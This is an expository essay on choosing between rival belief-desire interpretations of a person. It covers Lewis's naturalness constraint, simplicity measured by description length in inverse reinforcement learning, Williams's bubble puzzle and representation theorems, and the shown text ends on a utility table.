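# Naturalness and simplicity as ways to choose between rival accounts of what someone values and believes

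## The choice to be made: one person, several accounts of what they value and believe

People explain one another's actions by pairing beliefs with desires. For example, she took the umbrella because she expected rain and wanted to stay dry. One action rarely settles which pair is right, because an interpreter can usually make an odd desire fit the action by adding an odd belief. Philosophers of mind have therefore asked what makes it true that a person wants one thing rather than another. Machine learning researchers face the same difficulty when they try to get a computer to infer a person's goals from their behavior. There are two widely discussed proposals for choosing between equally good explanations. The first, from the American philosopher David Lewis, is to prefer beliefs and desires whose contents involve natural properties, roughly those whose instances really resemble one another.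 The second is to prefer the simplest account.

The standard example is also Lewis's. As Schwarz (2006) tells it in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, a diner called Mary orders mushroom soup. Presumably she wants mushroom soup and believes that ordering it will get her some. But she would do the same if she wanted a saucer of mud and believed that ordering mushroom soup would get her one.

The mud account becomes less plausible once the soup arrives and Mary looks at it and eats it, since people with working eyes tend to form true beliefs about what is in front of them. So Schwarz tries a different desire. Perhaps Mary wanted a mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is observing it, and now believes she has one. Nothing she sees could count against that belief. If she tells us she wanted ordinary mushroom soup, perhaps she thinks "ordinary mushroom soup" is the name for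 the kangaroo kind. This account is silly, but it predicts what Mary does and says, so an interpreter who rejects it needs a reason other than a failed prediction.

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) puts the problem in general form. He supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, the masses and charges of his particles, his history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. We know nothing about his beliefs, his desires or the meanings of his words, and have to work them out from the physical facts. His behaviour must also be described in physical terms. We can start from the fact that his fingers move along certain paths, but not from the fact that he signs a check, because signing involves an intention.

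Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how a detective could find Karl out. An engineer uses a rule for choosing between accounts to guess at something Mary wants anyway, but for Lewis the correct rule is part of what it is for her to want it.

### Two ways of writing an account down

In the machine-learning literature, a policy (π) is a complete rule for what an agent does in each situation. A reward function (R) gives a number to each action in each situation and stands for what the agent values. A planner (p) is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. A decomposition of the agent's policy is a planner and a reward function that together produce it, so that p(R) = π.

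*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses this format to criticise inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour. Those methods usually assume that people choose optimally, or optimally apart from random noise. But people also make systematic errors, for example through loss aversion, inconsistency over time and forgetfulness, and p has to include these errors. The observer therefore has to infer both p and the reward function from π. The paper assumes that the observer already knows π perfectly, so more data would not remove any ambiguity that remains.

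Suppose Mary can order the soup, or walk out and scoop some mud from the flower bed. The reward function R₁ gives 1 to ordering and 0 to scooping, and R₂ gives the reverse. Planner p₁ picks the action with the higher reward. Planner p₂ tries to do the same, but falsely believes that the kitchen serves mud and the flower bed holds soup. Then p₁(R₁) = p₂(R₂) = π, so both pairs have Mary ordering soup.

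Philosophers more often use a belief-desire assignment, a pair made up of a credence function and a utility function. The credence function (C) spreads probability over possible worlds, that is, over complete ways that everything might be. The utility function (U) gives each world a number for how good it would be by the agent's lights. When evidence e comes in, the agent updates: she drops the worlds that e rules out and scales up the others so that their probabilities again add up to 1. The expected utility of an action is then the average utility of the worlds still in play, with each world weighted by how probable it is given that action:

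EU(a) = Σ C(w | a, e) × U(w), summing over worlds w.

Suppose Mary is 95% sure that ordering will bring her soup, and she values a world where she gets soup at 1 and any other world at 0. Ordering then has an expected utility of 0.95. It has the same expected utility if she is instead 95% sure that ordering will bring her mud, and she values a world where she gets mud at 1 and any other world at 0.

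An assignment fits an agent if it matches what she does, and would do, given the evidence she receives. In the simplified model in Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), C and U fit if, whatever evidence the agent got, she would then do something with the highest expected utility available. This condition is demanding because it also covers evidence she never actually gets. If the waiter had offered Mary a real saucer of mud, she would have sent it back, so the mud account needs yet another belief to explain that. Lewis called the model's simplifications "dire" (it leaves out intentions, changes in basic values, and people's limits as logicians) but doubted that repairing them would remove the problem.

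The two formats represent mistakes differently. A planner-reward pair has no separate slot for beliefs, so Mary's error about the kitchen is one more limitation of p₂. A belief-desire assignment records that error explicitly in C, but neither C nor U has a slot for a bad choice. Suppose a smoker lights up while wanting above all to quit. A planner that includes weakness of will describes this easily. With C and U, the interpreter has to find some belief or desire that made lighting up the best option, or else accept that the assignment doesn't fit the choice. Lewis knew that nobody is an ideal maximiser. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* collects passages from Lewis's papers and letters to show that he wanted only "near-enough" rationality, a standard that most people meet most of the time. Still, unlike the planner-reward format, the belief-desire format usually assumes near-rational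 choice.

They also attach values to different things. R scores actions in situations, whereas U scores whole worlds, including the parts the agent never sees. The kangaroo soup is therefore easy to state as a belief-desire assignment. To state it with a reward function, one would first have to include what happens to the soup out of the agent's sight in the description of the situation.

### Why the brain does not settle it

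Looking inside Mary's head would not settle the argument. Lewis's interpreter already has all the physical facts about Karl, including the state of every particle in his brain. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis held that mental states are in fact neural states, and that a neural state is a desire because of its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects. A perfect scan, plus the laws of physics, would give us all of these roles. We might learn that a certain pattern of activity follows a look at the menu and, together with other patterns, leads to the sounds "mushroom soup, please", but we would still have to decide whether to call that pattern a desire for soup.

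Elliott explains this with a comparison from Lewis's letters. We assign numbers to temperatures so that relations between the numbers mirror relations between the temperatures, such as one being hotter than another. This lets us do arithmetic about heat, even though the numbers are not part of the temperatures themselves. In the same way, Lewis thought, we index brain states with contents ("there will be soup") because the contents help us keep track of each state's place in a network of causes and effects. More than one scheme of indexing can work, just as we can measure temperature in either Celsius or Fahrenheit.

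Some of this freedom is harmless. Doubling every number in U and adding three leaves all of Mary's choices the same, and Armstrong and Mindermann set aside the corresponding freedom in R as unproblematic for that reason. But whether Mary wants soup or mud matters. No formula converts a desire for one into a desire for the other, and somebody who wants to cook for her needs to know which she wants. People fix a temperature scale by agreeing on a unit and a zero point. On Elliott's reading, Lewis's extra constraints on content play a similar role for beliefs and desires.

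Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, gives a less contentious case of the same kind. In the Texas Instruments 58C, a mass-produced calculator, a certain hardware state is the state of having 6099241494 stored in register 17 because of its causal role in calculators of that model. A defective 58C in the same state also has the number stored, even though the state behaves oddly in that machine. Lewis wanted to interpret Karl's states in the same way, by what they do in people generally. This gives the interpreter much more to go on than one man's history, but it doesn't obviously help against the kangaroo soup account, which an ingenious interpreter could extend to everyone.

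Facts about the brain do rule out some accounts of what a person values and believes. In Elliott's reconstruction, Lewis's full condition of fit also covers the links between a person's states over time, so the contents before and after a piece of evidence have to be related by updating. An interpreter therefore can't say, for no reason, that Mary wants soup at noon and mud at one o'clock, but can still say that she wants mud all day and has beliefs to match. Lewis argued from his simplified model that perverse assignments of this sort are always available.

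Many philosophers reject this picture. According to Elliott, the common view today is that the brain holds inner representations with their own contents, which come from, for example, causal contact with the environment or biological function. A good enough science might then work out Mary's desires from her brain. Lewis thought inner representations were a plausible guess about neurophysiology but not part of what we mean by "belief" and "desire", and any sentences in the head would need interpreting too.

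### Grue, and a thousand coin tosses

The easiest way to understand natural properties is through a puzzle about prediction. It uses the word "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman made famous in the 1950s. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date, say the first day of 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fit every observation to date, but they disagree about emeralds first dug up in 2100. Kangaroo soup has the same structure, since it matches ordinary soup wherever anybody looks.

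In *New Work*, Lewis counts any class of things as a property, so any two things share infinitely many properties. Green and grue are both properties in this sense, but green is more natural. Natural properties are the ones that make things resemble each other when they share them, and that matter to what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis suggests mass and charge as examples of the most natural properties, counts being metallic as imperfectly natural, and gives "being a club or a tub or a pub" as an arbitrary grouping. He then applies the distinction to what people believe. Other things equal, we should credit Karl with expecting emeralds to be green, not grue. Lewis calls a content's suitability to be meant or thought about its "eligibility", which depends at least partly on naturalness.

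The famous mud example is a poor illustration of how naturalness could decide between accounts. Schwarz observes that mud and mushroom soup differ little in objective naturalness. Lewis relied on a separate presumption against mud, that a basic craving for a saucer of it would be unintelligible. He grouped this with the presumption about naturalness, and another about inductive habits, as "principles of humanity". So naturalness doesn't rule out the mud, though it might rule out the kangaroo soup.

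Simplicity needs a measure as well, and Armstrong and Mindermann use description length. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it in a given programming language. Suppose one string of a thousand digits repeats "01" five hundred times, and another records a thousand tosses of a fair coin. A one-line program can print the first, but almost certainly no program for the second is much shorter than one that contains the whole string. Planners and reward functions can also be written as strings, so an interpreter can look for the pair with the shortest description among all those with p(R) = π.

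The length of a description depends on the programming language chosen, and Goodman's puzzle shows why this is a difficulty. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue and examined before 2100, and to things that are green and not examined by then. Defining "grue" in English takes a clause about dates, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need such a clause to define "green". Armstrong and Mindermann note that description lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that the constant can be arbitrarily large. Lewis meant naturalness to avoid this problem, since whether green things resemble one another is not supposed to depend on anyone's vocabulary.

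Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that length alone can choose between accounts, because the shortest decompositions include degenerate ones, which fit perfectly by copying the policy into the planner or the reward. They conclude that an interpreter also needs normative assumptions about values or rationality, which observation alone cannot supply.

### Breaking a tie and trading off

An interpreter can use naturalness or simplicity either as a tie-breaker or in a trade-off with fit. With a tie-breaker, the interpreter considers only the accounts that fit best and chooses the most natural or the simplest of them. In a trade-off, greater naturalness or simplicity can make up for somewhat worse fit.

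Suppose Mary has eaten at the restaurant a hundred times. She ordered soup on ninety-nine visits, but last 14 March she ordered liver by a slip of the tongue. On one assignment, she wants soup every day. On another, she wants soup every day except that 14 March, when she wanted to say "liver" and look puzzled at the result. The second assignment fits all hundred visits. If naturalness is only a tie-breaker, the second wins on fit alone. If naturalness is traded off against fit, the first can win, with the liver order counted as a mistake, but we then have to say how much misfit a given gain in naturalness can outweigh.

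Lewis can accommodate the slip to some extent even without a trade-off, because his principles concern what a state typically causes and so allow occasional exceptions. The question hardly arises in the planner-reward format, because a decomposition has to yield the policy exactly. The slip becomes a quirk of the planner p, and description length is used only to choose among decompositions that already fit perfectly.

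Scholars disagree about which use Lewis intended. Elliott takes the further constraints on belief and desire to be mainly tie-breakers. But when Lewis discusses word meaning in *New Work*, he asks for "give and take" between eligibility and other factors, and in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984) he says that eligibility trades off against the truth of a speaker's total theory. Schwarz argues that Lewis was there repairing a theory of language he did not hold. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, reads the same material as Lewis's own account and presents naturalness as more of a filter. On this reading, gerrymandered interpretations are ruled out first, and the best remaining one may make the speaker's theory only approximately true. Ruling them out can also reduce fit, but there is no set rate at which naturalness is traded against fit.

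Sometimes no standard will single out one of the best accounts. An engineer would treat this as ignorance about which account is right, and as a reason to be careful about what to cook. Lewis accepted in his postscripts that if several schemes of interpretation tie for best and conflict, what Karl believes and wants is to that extent indeterminate.

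## Listing the rivals: how to build accounts that fit equally well

The kangaroo soup was a single rival, invented for a single diner. In *New Work*, Lewis gave a general method for turning any belief-desire assignment that fits a person into many others that fit just as well. (Armstrong and Mindermann build their rivals differently, by altering a planner and its reward function together.)

The method uses Lewis's simplified model, in which C is Karl's credences before he has any evidence and U is his basic values, which never change. C and U fit Karl if, whatever evidence e he receives, it would put him in a state that causes him to maximise expected utility, given U and C updated on e. This is the model's only test of fit.

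### Swapping worlds

We start with a sensible account that fits Karl. We then sort the possible worlds into groups, putting two worlds together if Karl receives the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Most groups contain very different kinds of worlds. Any group with an ordinary world also includes worlds where the regularities Karl relies on break down wherever he isn't looking, and worlds where everything he never observes is horrible.

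Each group has a total credence and an average utility, with each world weighted by its credence. An interpreter can redistribute credence and utility within the group in any way that keeps both figures the same. The simplest way is to take two worlds in the group and give each the other's credence and utility.

Fit survives because Karl's evidence and options never divide a group. He hits a lever in every world of a group or in none of them, and the same goes for any evidence he might receive. We can therefore calculate the expected utility of an action group by group:

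EU(a) = Σ C(g | a, e) × U(g), summing over groups g, where U(g) is the average utility of g.

This formula doesn't refer to individual worlds. That remains true after new evidence, because updating removes whole groups and scales up the rest, leaving the average within each remaining group unchanged.

*Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) describes a case in which Karl sees a pile of banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw. If he hits the near end, the notes will fly up and he can catch them. To put numbers on this case and keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are only four possible worlds. In the two strange ones, things behave normally around Karl and bizarrely everywhere else.

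| World | Credence before | Utility before | Credence after | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl hits, normal world | 0.49 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Karl hits, strange world | 0.01 | 0 | 0.49 | 10 |
| Karl doesn't hit, normal world | 0.49 | 2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Karl doesn't hit, strange world | 0.01 | 0 | 0.49 | 2 |

Before the swap, hitting has an expected utility of (0.49 × 10 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.5 = 9.8, and not hitting has (0.49 × 2 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.5 = 1.96, so Karl hits. After the swap, we add the same products in a different order and get the same totals, so he still hits. But he has gone from being 98% sure that the world is normal to being 98% sure that it is strange, and his values have changed to match, so he now values money only if the world is strange.

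An interpreter can also build rival accounts without swapping. As Williams points out, they could assign a group's whole credence to one world and give that world the group's average utility, or spread the credence evenly across the group's worlds. They could even leave credence and utility undefined for anything smaller than a group.

This method can produce the kangaroo soup but not the saucer of mud. The kangaroo soup changes only when nobody is observing it, so Mary's evidence and behaviour stay the same. But mud looks different from soup, so a world where the waiter brings mud belongs to a different group from one where he brings soup, and rearranging worlds within a group can't make Mary expect mud.

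### Karl in his bubble

Williams calls the resulting problem the bubble puzzle. On the sensible account, Karl thinks he lives in a normal world, wants to be rich in it, and so hits the seesaw. On the rival account, he thinks things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him. He wants to be rich in a world like that, but doesn't care whether he is rich or poor in a world that is normal everywhere.

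Karl's bubble is a part of the world big enough to determine all the evidence he receives and everything he does. If we keep the bubble from the actual world and replace everything outside it with empty space, the new world belongs to the same group as the actual one, so an interpreter can transfer all of the actual world's credence to it.

The size of the bubble depends on what counts as evidence and action. For someone in a windowless room, it might stop at the walls. Someone looking at the night sky has an enormous bubble if the stars are part of the evidence, and a much smaller one if the evidence is only that there are points of light. If evidence consists only of sensations, and actions only of acts of will, the bubble shrinks to Karl's own mind. Williams doesn't choose between these views, because the puzzle arises on all of them.

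If having beliefs were only a matter of fit, there would be no fact about whether Karl ever thinks about distant stars, rather than about a world that merely looks from here as if it had some. One could accept this, or follow the idealist George Berkeley, who held that ordinary objects are made up of ideas in the mind. On that view, two worlds with the same experiences are the same world, so there is nothing to swap. Lewis instead added eligibility as a further constraint on content.

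Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, thinks there is an easier solution. Suppose Karl can see that two things are a metre apart. His concept of a metre could get its content from what he sees, and he could then use the concept to think that there are objects 200 metres away, even if he can only see for 100. An interpreter who gave that thought a different content would also have to change the content of Karl's perceptions. This seems right, but it assumes that thoughts have parts that keep their content from one thought to another, as words keep their meaning across sentences. Many philosophers accept that, but Lewis kept it out of his definition of belief, so he couldn't have given this answer without changing his theory.

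### Evidential and causal decision theory

The proof that swapping preserves fit relies on Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good you would expect things to be if you learned you had done it. The formula above calculates this rating.

Lewis himself preferred causal decision theory, which rates an action by what it would bring about. The two theories disagree when an action is a sign of something it doesn't cause. For example, suppose a gene gives people both a love of chewing gum and a throat disease. Finding yourself chewing gum is then bad news, but giving it up does nothing for your throat. Causal decision theorists deal with such cases by listing the causal backgrounds k, which are hypotheses about how the things outside the agent's control are arranged. They work out how good the action would be against each background, and weight the results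 by the agent's credence in the backgrounds:

EU(a) = Σ C(k) × EU(a, given k), summing over backgrounds k.

The weight is C(k), not C(k | a). A normal world and its bubble twin have different causal backgrounds, so swapping them can change the weights. Williams shows that Lewis's argument, as Lewis gave it, therefore fails.

We can see this by altering one number in the table. Let the strange world where Karl doesn't hit have a utility of 9, perhaps because something wonderful happens there on the far side of the galaxy. Both theories then give hitting 9.8 and not hitting 2.14. Now swap the two worlds where Karl hits, and leave the other two alone. Evidential decision theory still gives 9.8 and 2.14. But Karl's credence in the strange background has gone up from 0.02 to 0.5, so causal decision theory gives hitting 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, and not hitting 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. He ought to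 leave the seesaw alone, and the new account no longer fits. (Williams's own example is about whether to announce a tax. There a swap takes the value of announcing from 7.8 to −45, although announcing still comes out ahead. The credences add up to 0.98, but this doesn't affect the point.)

So the short argument in *New Work* fails on the theory of choice Lewis himself held. Williams repairs it by swapping entire backgrounds, so that the normal and strange backgrounds exchange credences and utilities within each group. With the altered numbers, this swap makes Karl's credence in the strange background 0.98, and the expected utilities are again 9.8 and 2.14. The swap in the table already did this, because it exchanged normal and strange in both groups at once. The repair requires both backgrounds to be compatible with everything Karl might see and do, and bubble worlds are designed to meet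 that condition.

A causal decision theorist therefore faces fewer rivals. An interpreter can't swap a normal world for a strange one in one group and ignore the other groups. But the bubble account is still a rival.

Williams also drops the assumption that people learn things for certain. Suppose Karl glimpses the banknotes in poor light and becomes only 90% confident that they are there. On Jeffrey's rule, his new credences are a weighted average of the credences he would have if he were sure the notes were there, with 90% of the weight, and those he would have if he were sure they weren't, with 10%. Swapping preserves fit for both sets of credences, so it preserves fit for their average. The argument would fail if some experience could directly change Karl's credence that the world is strange a long way off, since normal and strange worlds would then fall into different groups. A friend's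 testimony might do this. Williams thinks anyone relying on this objection has a lot of work to do, because nobody has a settled theory of which credences experience changes directly.

### Why representation theorems don't restore uniqueness

Some results in decision theory, called representation theorems, seem to rule out equally good rival accounts. Frank Ramsey (1931) and Leonard Savage (1954) each set conditions on a person's preferences, for example that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. They proved that if someone meets all the conditions, only one credence function and one utility function (apart from the choice of scale) could have produced those preferences through expected utility. If choices show preferences, enough of Karl's choices would seem to settle whether he believes in the bubble.

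Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, argues that the representation theorems are correct but don't apply to Lewis's problem. The theorems start from a ranking of all Karl's options, but Lewis's interpreter knows only what Karl would do after each possible stream of evidence, which isn't enough to recover the ranking.

Suppose Karl ranks four options, from best to worst, as a, b, c, d, and so does a. To find out whether he prefers b to c, we have to rule out a, and we can do that only by changing his evidence. His new evidence would have to be just that he will do b or c, because anything more might change which he prefers. But Karl's evidence consists of sights, sounds and smells, and no sequence of these amounts to just that. Giving him more options wouldn't help. If he could make any proposition true at will, he would always choose the best world still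 open to him, so we might learn how he ranks worlds, but not how he ranks uncertain prospects.

What someone would choose if they had only two options doesn't always show which of the two they prefer, because taking away other options can change what they believe. Economists have often treated such choices as revealing preferences, but Elliott gives a counterexample in *Radical Misinterpretation*. Karl is cycling along a two-lane path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in the same lane. He would most like to change lanes. His second choice is to carry on and let the other cyclist go around him, and his last is to stop. Suppose he can no longer change lanes. If he doesn't know this, he will try to change lanes anyway. If he does find out, he may well suppose that the other cyclist is stuck too, and stop. We would then wrongly conclude that he prefers stopping to carrying on.

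Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, go further and argue that even an interpreter who knew all Karl's preferences couldn't determine his credences. On their view, each of the existing theorems either allows several credence functions, applies to nobody, or requires information that the physical facts don't supply.

Under Jeffrey's theory, several accounts can fit the same preferences equally well, because preferences fix only the product of credence and utility for each proposition. For example, take the proposition that it will snow in London in December 2020 and Karl will have a successful career, and the same proposition about Copenhagen. Suppose utility averages zero over all worlds, and Karl gives the London proposition a credence of 0.20 and a utility of 2, and the Copenhagen one a credence of 0.22 and a utility of 1. We can build a rival account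 by multiplying each world's credence by 1 + U/2, where U is that world's utility, and dividing its utility by the same amount. As long as every world's utility is above −2, the credences still add up to 1 and all the preferences stay the same. But the London proposition now has a credence of 0.40 and a utility of 1, and the Copenhagen one has a credence of 0.33 and a utility of about 0.67, so the rival account has Karl thinking the London proposition more likely than the Copenhagen one, the reverse of the original.

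This way of making rivals differs from Lewis's, and it is more worrying in one respect, because it changes the credence of whole groups and so lets the accounts disagree about things right in front of Karl. Neither account is bizarre. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson say in a footnote that naturalness can't decide between them, because the two credence functions needn't differ in naturalness.

Savage's theorem picks out a single credence function, but only for people with preferences about impossible acts. For every outcome, Savage requires an act that would produce it whatever state the world is in. Gaifman and Liu (2018) reduce this to two such acts, but one act would still have to lead to the same outcome whether a meteorite kills everyone soon or humanity carries on for another 200,000 years.

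The decision theorist James Joyce adds to Jeffrey's theory a ranking of propositions by how confident the person is in them. This works, but the ranking is part of what the interpreter was supposed to find out about Karl. Another decision theorist, Richard Bradley, adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". We can offer someone a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but it is hard to imagine how we would offer them a choice between the two conditionals.

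Hattiangadi and Stefánsson intend all this as an objection to Lewis, who on their reading relied on Jeffrey's theorem to get from behaviour to beliefs. Elliott replies that Lewis didn't rely on it. He argues that the theorem's conditions are stronger than anything Jeffrey's theory of choice requires, let alone common-sense psychology, and that Lewis never claimed that preferences alone fix a person's beliefs. Elliott seems to be right about Lewis, but both sides agree that the theorems don't narrow the rival accounts to one.

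### What counterfactuals and other people add

The dispute over the theorems is part of a larger one about whether Lewis was a behaviourist. Many readers think he held that Karl's beliefs and desires are whichever ones make the best sense of Karl's own behaviour, given his own evidence. Parts of the 1974 paper do read that way. Lewis later called the paper "too behaviouristic" in a letter, and Elliott describes two ways in which Lewis's actual theory differed from this reading.

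Lewis counted what Karl would have done on other evidence, as the definition of fit requires. Karl may be afraid of clowns because he would run if he saw one, even if he never does. Past alternatives also count. Suppose someone knocked at noon and Karl answered the door. What he would have done if the phone had rung instead still bears on what he believes now, because a single set of starting credences has to account for both responses.

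The other lesson, from the defective calculator, is that what a state typically does across a population matters more than what it does in one member. Karl might believe he is a fool and want to be famous even if nothing he does suggests it, as long as he is in the states that usually play the roles of that belief and that desire in other people. For the same reason, Lewis could say that a completely paralysed person is in pain.

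These corrections rule out many bad accounts, such as the one on which Karl hit the seesaw because he enjoys hitting seesaws. That account explains what he did, but gets wrong what he would have done if there had been no money on the other end. The bubble account passes that test, because Lewis's method preserves Karl's choices after every stream of evidence. Like the kangaroo soup account, it can also be extended to everyone, if the interpreter puts each person at the centre of their own bubble.

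Some rivals don't need any rearranging. Elliott discusses one, originally from Williams, in which a person is always certain that the only thing she can do is what she in fact does. Whatever she does is then trivially the best of her options. Elliott answers that nobody who started with reasonable beliefs and had a normal run of evidence would end up thinking this. That is plausible, but it depends partly on the starting beliefs being reasonable, and requiring that of Karl goes beyond fit.

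A more realistic model of Karl's psychology probably wouldn't help much either. Elliott expects relaxing the standards of rationality would mostly let more accounts in. Dropping the assumption that Karl's basic values never change might rule some out, however. Suppose that people who believe they are in a loving relationship come to care more and more about their partner's welfare. An account on which Karl secretly believes he isn't in one would then predict different values later on, and therefore different choices. Elliott doubts that values change regularly enough for this to remove all the rivals.

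A finer-grained way of reading the brain would remove some of them. So far the interpreter has assigned C and U together, as a pair, to Karl's total state. Suppose instead that one part of the state carries his credences and another part his values. We can then ask what each part would do in combination with a different partner. Elliott's example is a single group of three worlds:

| Account | Credences | Utilities | Average utility |
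|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 3, 6, 9 | 7 |
| Levelled | 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 7, 7, 5 | 7 |
| Reversed | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 9, 6, 3 | 7 |

Combining the original credences with the levelled utilities gives an average of 6, while combining the levelled credences with the original utilities gives 4.5. The two sets of credences therefore play different roles, and an interpreter could in principle tell them apart, although a difference in averages won't always change what Karl does. The reversed account is harder to rule out. It attaches exactly the same numbers to different worlds, so each part of the original has a counterpart with exactly the same role. Most of the rearrangements Williams describes involve new numbers, as the levelled account does, and this test could rule out many of them. It can't rule out Lewis's swap, which only moves the old numbers around, or the bubble account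 if an interpreter builds it by swapping.

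## Scoring an account by its contents: Lewis's proposal

The rival accounts all fit Karl's evidence and behaviour, but some give him much odder beliefs and desires than others, and Lewis counted the oddness against them. On his view, a state is the belief that emeralds are green partly because of its causal role in linking what Karl sees to what he does. Other contents would also fit that role, and the state has this content partly because it is more eligible than the others. Lewis called this eligibility requirement the "saving constraint", and first worked it out in reply to an argument about language.

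### From words to thoughts

The argument comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose our words mean whatever would make the theory we accept true. For example, we might accept that all swans are white, having never come across the black ones in Australia. If a word can stand for any class of things, then "white" could stand for the class containing all the white things plus those black swans, which would make our sentence true. More generally, as long as a theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, some way of matching words to classes will make the whole theory true. Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory, one that passes every test we could run, might still be false.

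Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, found this incredible, and inferred that something besides our theory limits what our words can mean. He adopted G. H. Merrill's proposal that words can refer only to things and classes that real similarities and differences mark off from the rest. The white things are then a better candidate than the patched-up class, and our sentence about swans is false, as it should be. Lewis made eligibility for reference a matter of degree, because we can, if we try, refer to an object made of unrelated things, such as his example of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe.

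Putnam objected to any proposal of this kind that saying words refer to natural properties only adds a sentence to our theory, and the words in that sentence need interpreting too. We could interpret "natural" as applying to whichever classes we have already picked. Lewis replied that an interpretation has to conform to the constraint, not just make the sentence about the constraint true. Similarly, a guest wearing a scarf can't comply with a restaurant's rule requiring ties by deciding that "tie" means scarf. Stalnaker finds this reply wholly persuasive, though he criticises much else in Lewis's account.

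At the end of *New Work*, Lewis concedes that Putnam's puzzle leaves out most of what we do with language and almost all of thought. So he sets language aside and asks what gives Karl's mental states their contents. The perverse accounts of these contents come from rearranging possible worlds, but the remedy is much the same. A content is ineligible if it would have Karl believe that he has, or want to have, severely unnatural properties.

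However, naturalness plays a smaller role here than in the reply to Putnam. Schwarz points out in *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints* that many of Lewis's constraints on thought are causal. For example, a state is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round if round things typically cause it.

Lewis thought that the constraint is part of what it is to believe or want something, and that without it we couldn't work out what Karl thinks. He therefore didn't mean it as a discovery that people happen to think in fairly natural terms, or as a hunch that interpreters should adopt without evidence. On either of those readings, we could work out what Karl thinks first and then check how natural it is.

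### Three presumptions about people

Under the principles of humanity, an interpreter should give Karl the attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived his life. These attitudes can include false beliefs. If his only clock stopped at noon, he should believe at three o'clock that it is noon. Elliott, drawing on Lewis's later paper "Reduction of Mind", separates three defeasible presumptions. Facts about the person can override any of them.

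The presumption that counts against the saucer of mud limits basic desires, which are desires for things wanted for their own sake. A potter may want mud, but not for its own sake. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis had stated this presumption as a comparison with ourselves. A single set of basic values should yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with his beliefs. Schwarz objects that a theory of what desires are, in physical terms, can't take the contents of our own desires as given. He suggests replacing the comparison with a list of particular principles, such as that people have no basic desire for a saucer of mud.

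Another presumption concerns inductive habits, or how someone goes from evidence to expectations. Suppose Karl starts out with a credence of 0.1 that all emeralds are green and 0.0001 that all emeralds are grue. Both hypotheses predict every green emerald he sees before 2100, so updating multiplies both credences by the same factor, and the first stays a thousand times as large as the second. If the starting credences were swapped, the same emeralds would leave him expecting blue ones in 2100. An interpreter can't tell from Karl's evidence which way round they were. Lewis presumes that Karl began by finding the green hypothesis much more plausible.

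The remaining presumption is about the contents themselves, and it relies on naturalness. Lewis's example of an ineligible content is a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. The desire is ineligible because it joins two unrelated aims with a condition about the calendar, though there is nothing odd about wanting a long life.

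Lewis applies the same idea to a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. "Quaddition" gives the same answers as addition up to some very high limit, but gives 5 if either number is above it. A student doing sums has never reached the limit, and if she did, she might complain that the problem was too hard. So neither what she has done nor what she would do shows whether she intends to add or to quadd. Lewis answers that she intends to add, because quadding needs an extra "or" and is therefore less natural. This difference is enough to favour adding without further evidence. She could still intend to quadd, but only by making a special effort, such as telling herself explicitly that she will take up quadding to tease philosophers. The claim that she is still adding would then fit her badly.

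Expecting grue emeralds seems to go against two of these presumptions at once. Elliott lists it under contents, but it is also bad induction. Someone can go against one presumption without the other. A gambler who thinks that black is due after a long run of red has a bad inductive habit, but "the next spin will be black" is an ordinary thing to think.

Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, argues that naturalness matters to content only because it matters to what is reasonable. A person would need more evidence to reasonably believe that emeralds are grue than that they are green, so an interpreter who gives Karl the grue belief on his actual evidence needlessly makes him out to be unreasonable. This works well for beliefs, but it is less clear how it would cover the Monday desire, since people's basic desires don't rest on evidence.

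### Applying the presumptions to Karl

On the strange account of the seesaw, Karl expects things to be bizarre everywhere except around him, and he values money only if they are. The presumption about inductive habits rules out this account because reasonable people expect the parts of the world they haven't seen to resemble the parts they have. The presumption about basic desires also rules it out, since it is hard to see why anyone would want to be rich only if things are bizarre in distant galaxies.

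Whether the presumption about contents also applies depends on what the distant regions are like. If they follow a patchwork of arbitrary rules, Karl's beliefs about them are gerrymandered. If they are empty, as in one version of the bubble account, then "there is nothing beyond a certain distance" doesn't look especially unnatural, so we have to rely mostly on the other two presumptions.

Lewis also mentioned worlds where everything Karl never observes is horrible. We can use these to build a rival that leaves all his credences alone:

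| World | Credence | Original utility | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl hits, things are fine elsewhere | 0.49 | 10 | 9 |
| Karl hits, things are horrible elsewhere | 0.01 | 0 | 49 |
| Karl doesn't hit, things are fine elsewhere | 0.49 | 2 | 1 |
| Karl doesn't hit, things are horrible elsewhere | 0.01 | 0 | 49 |

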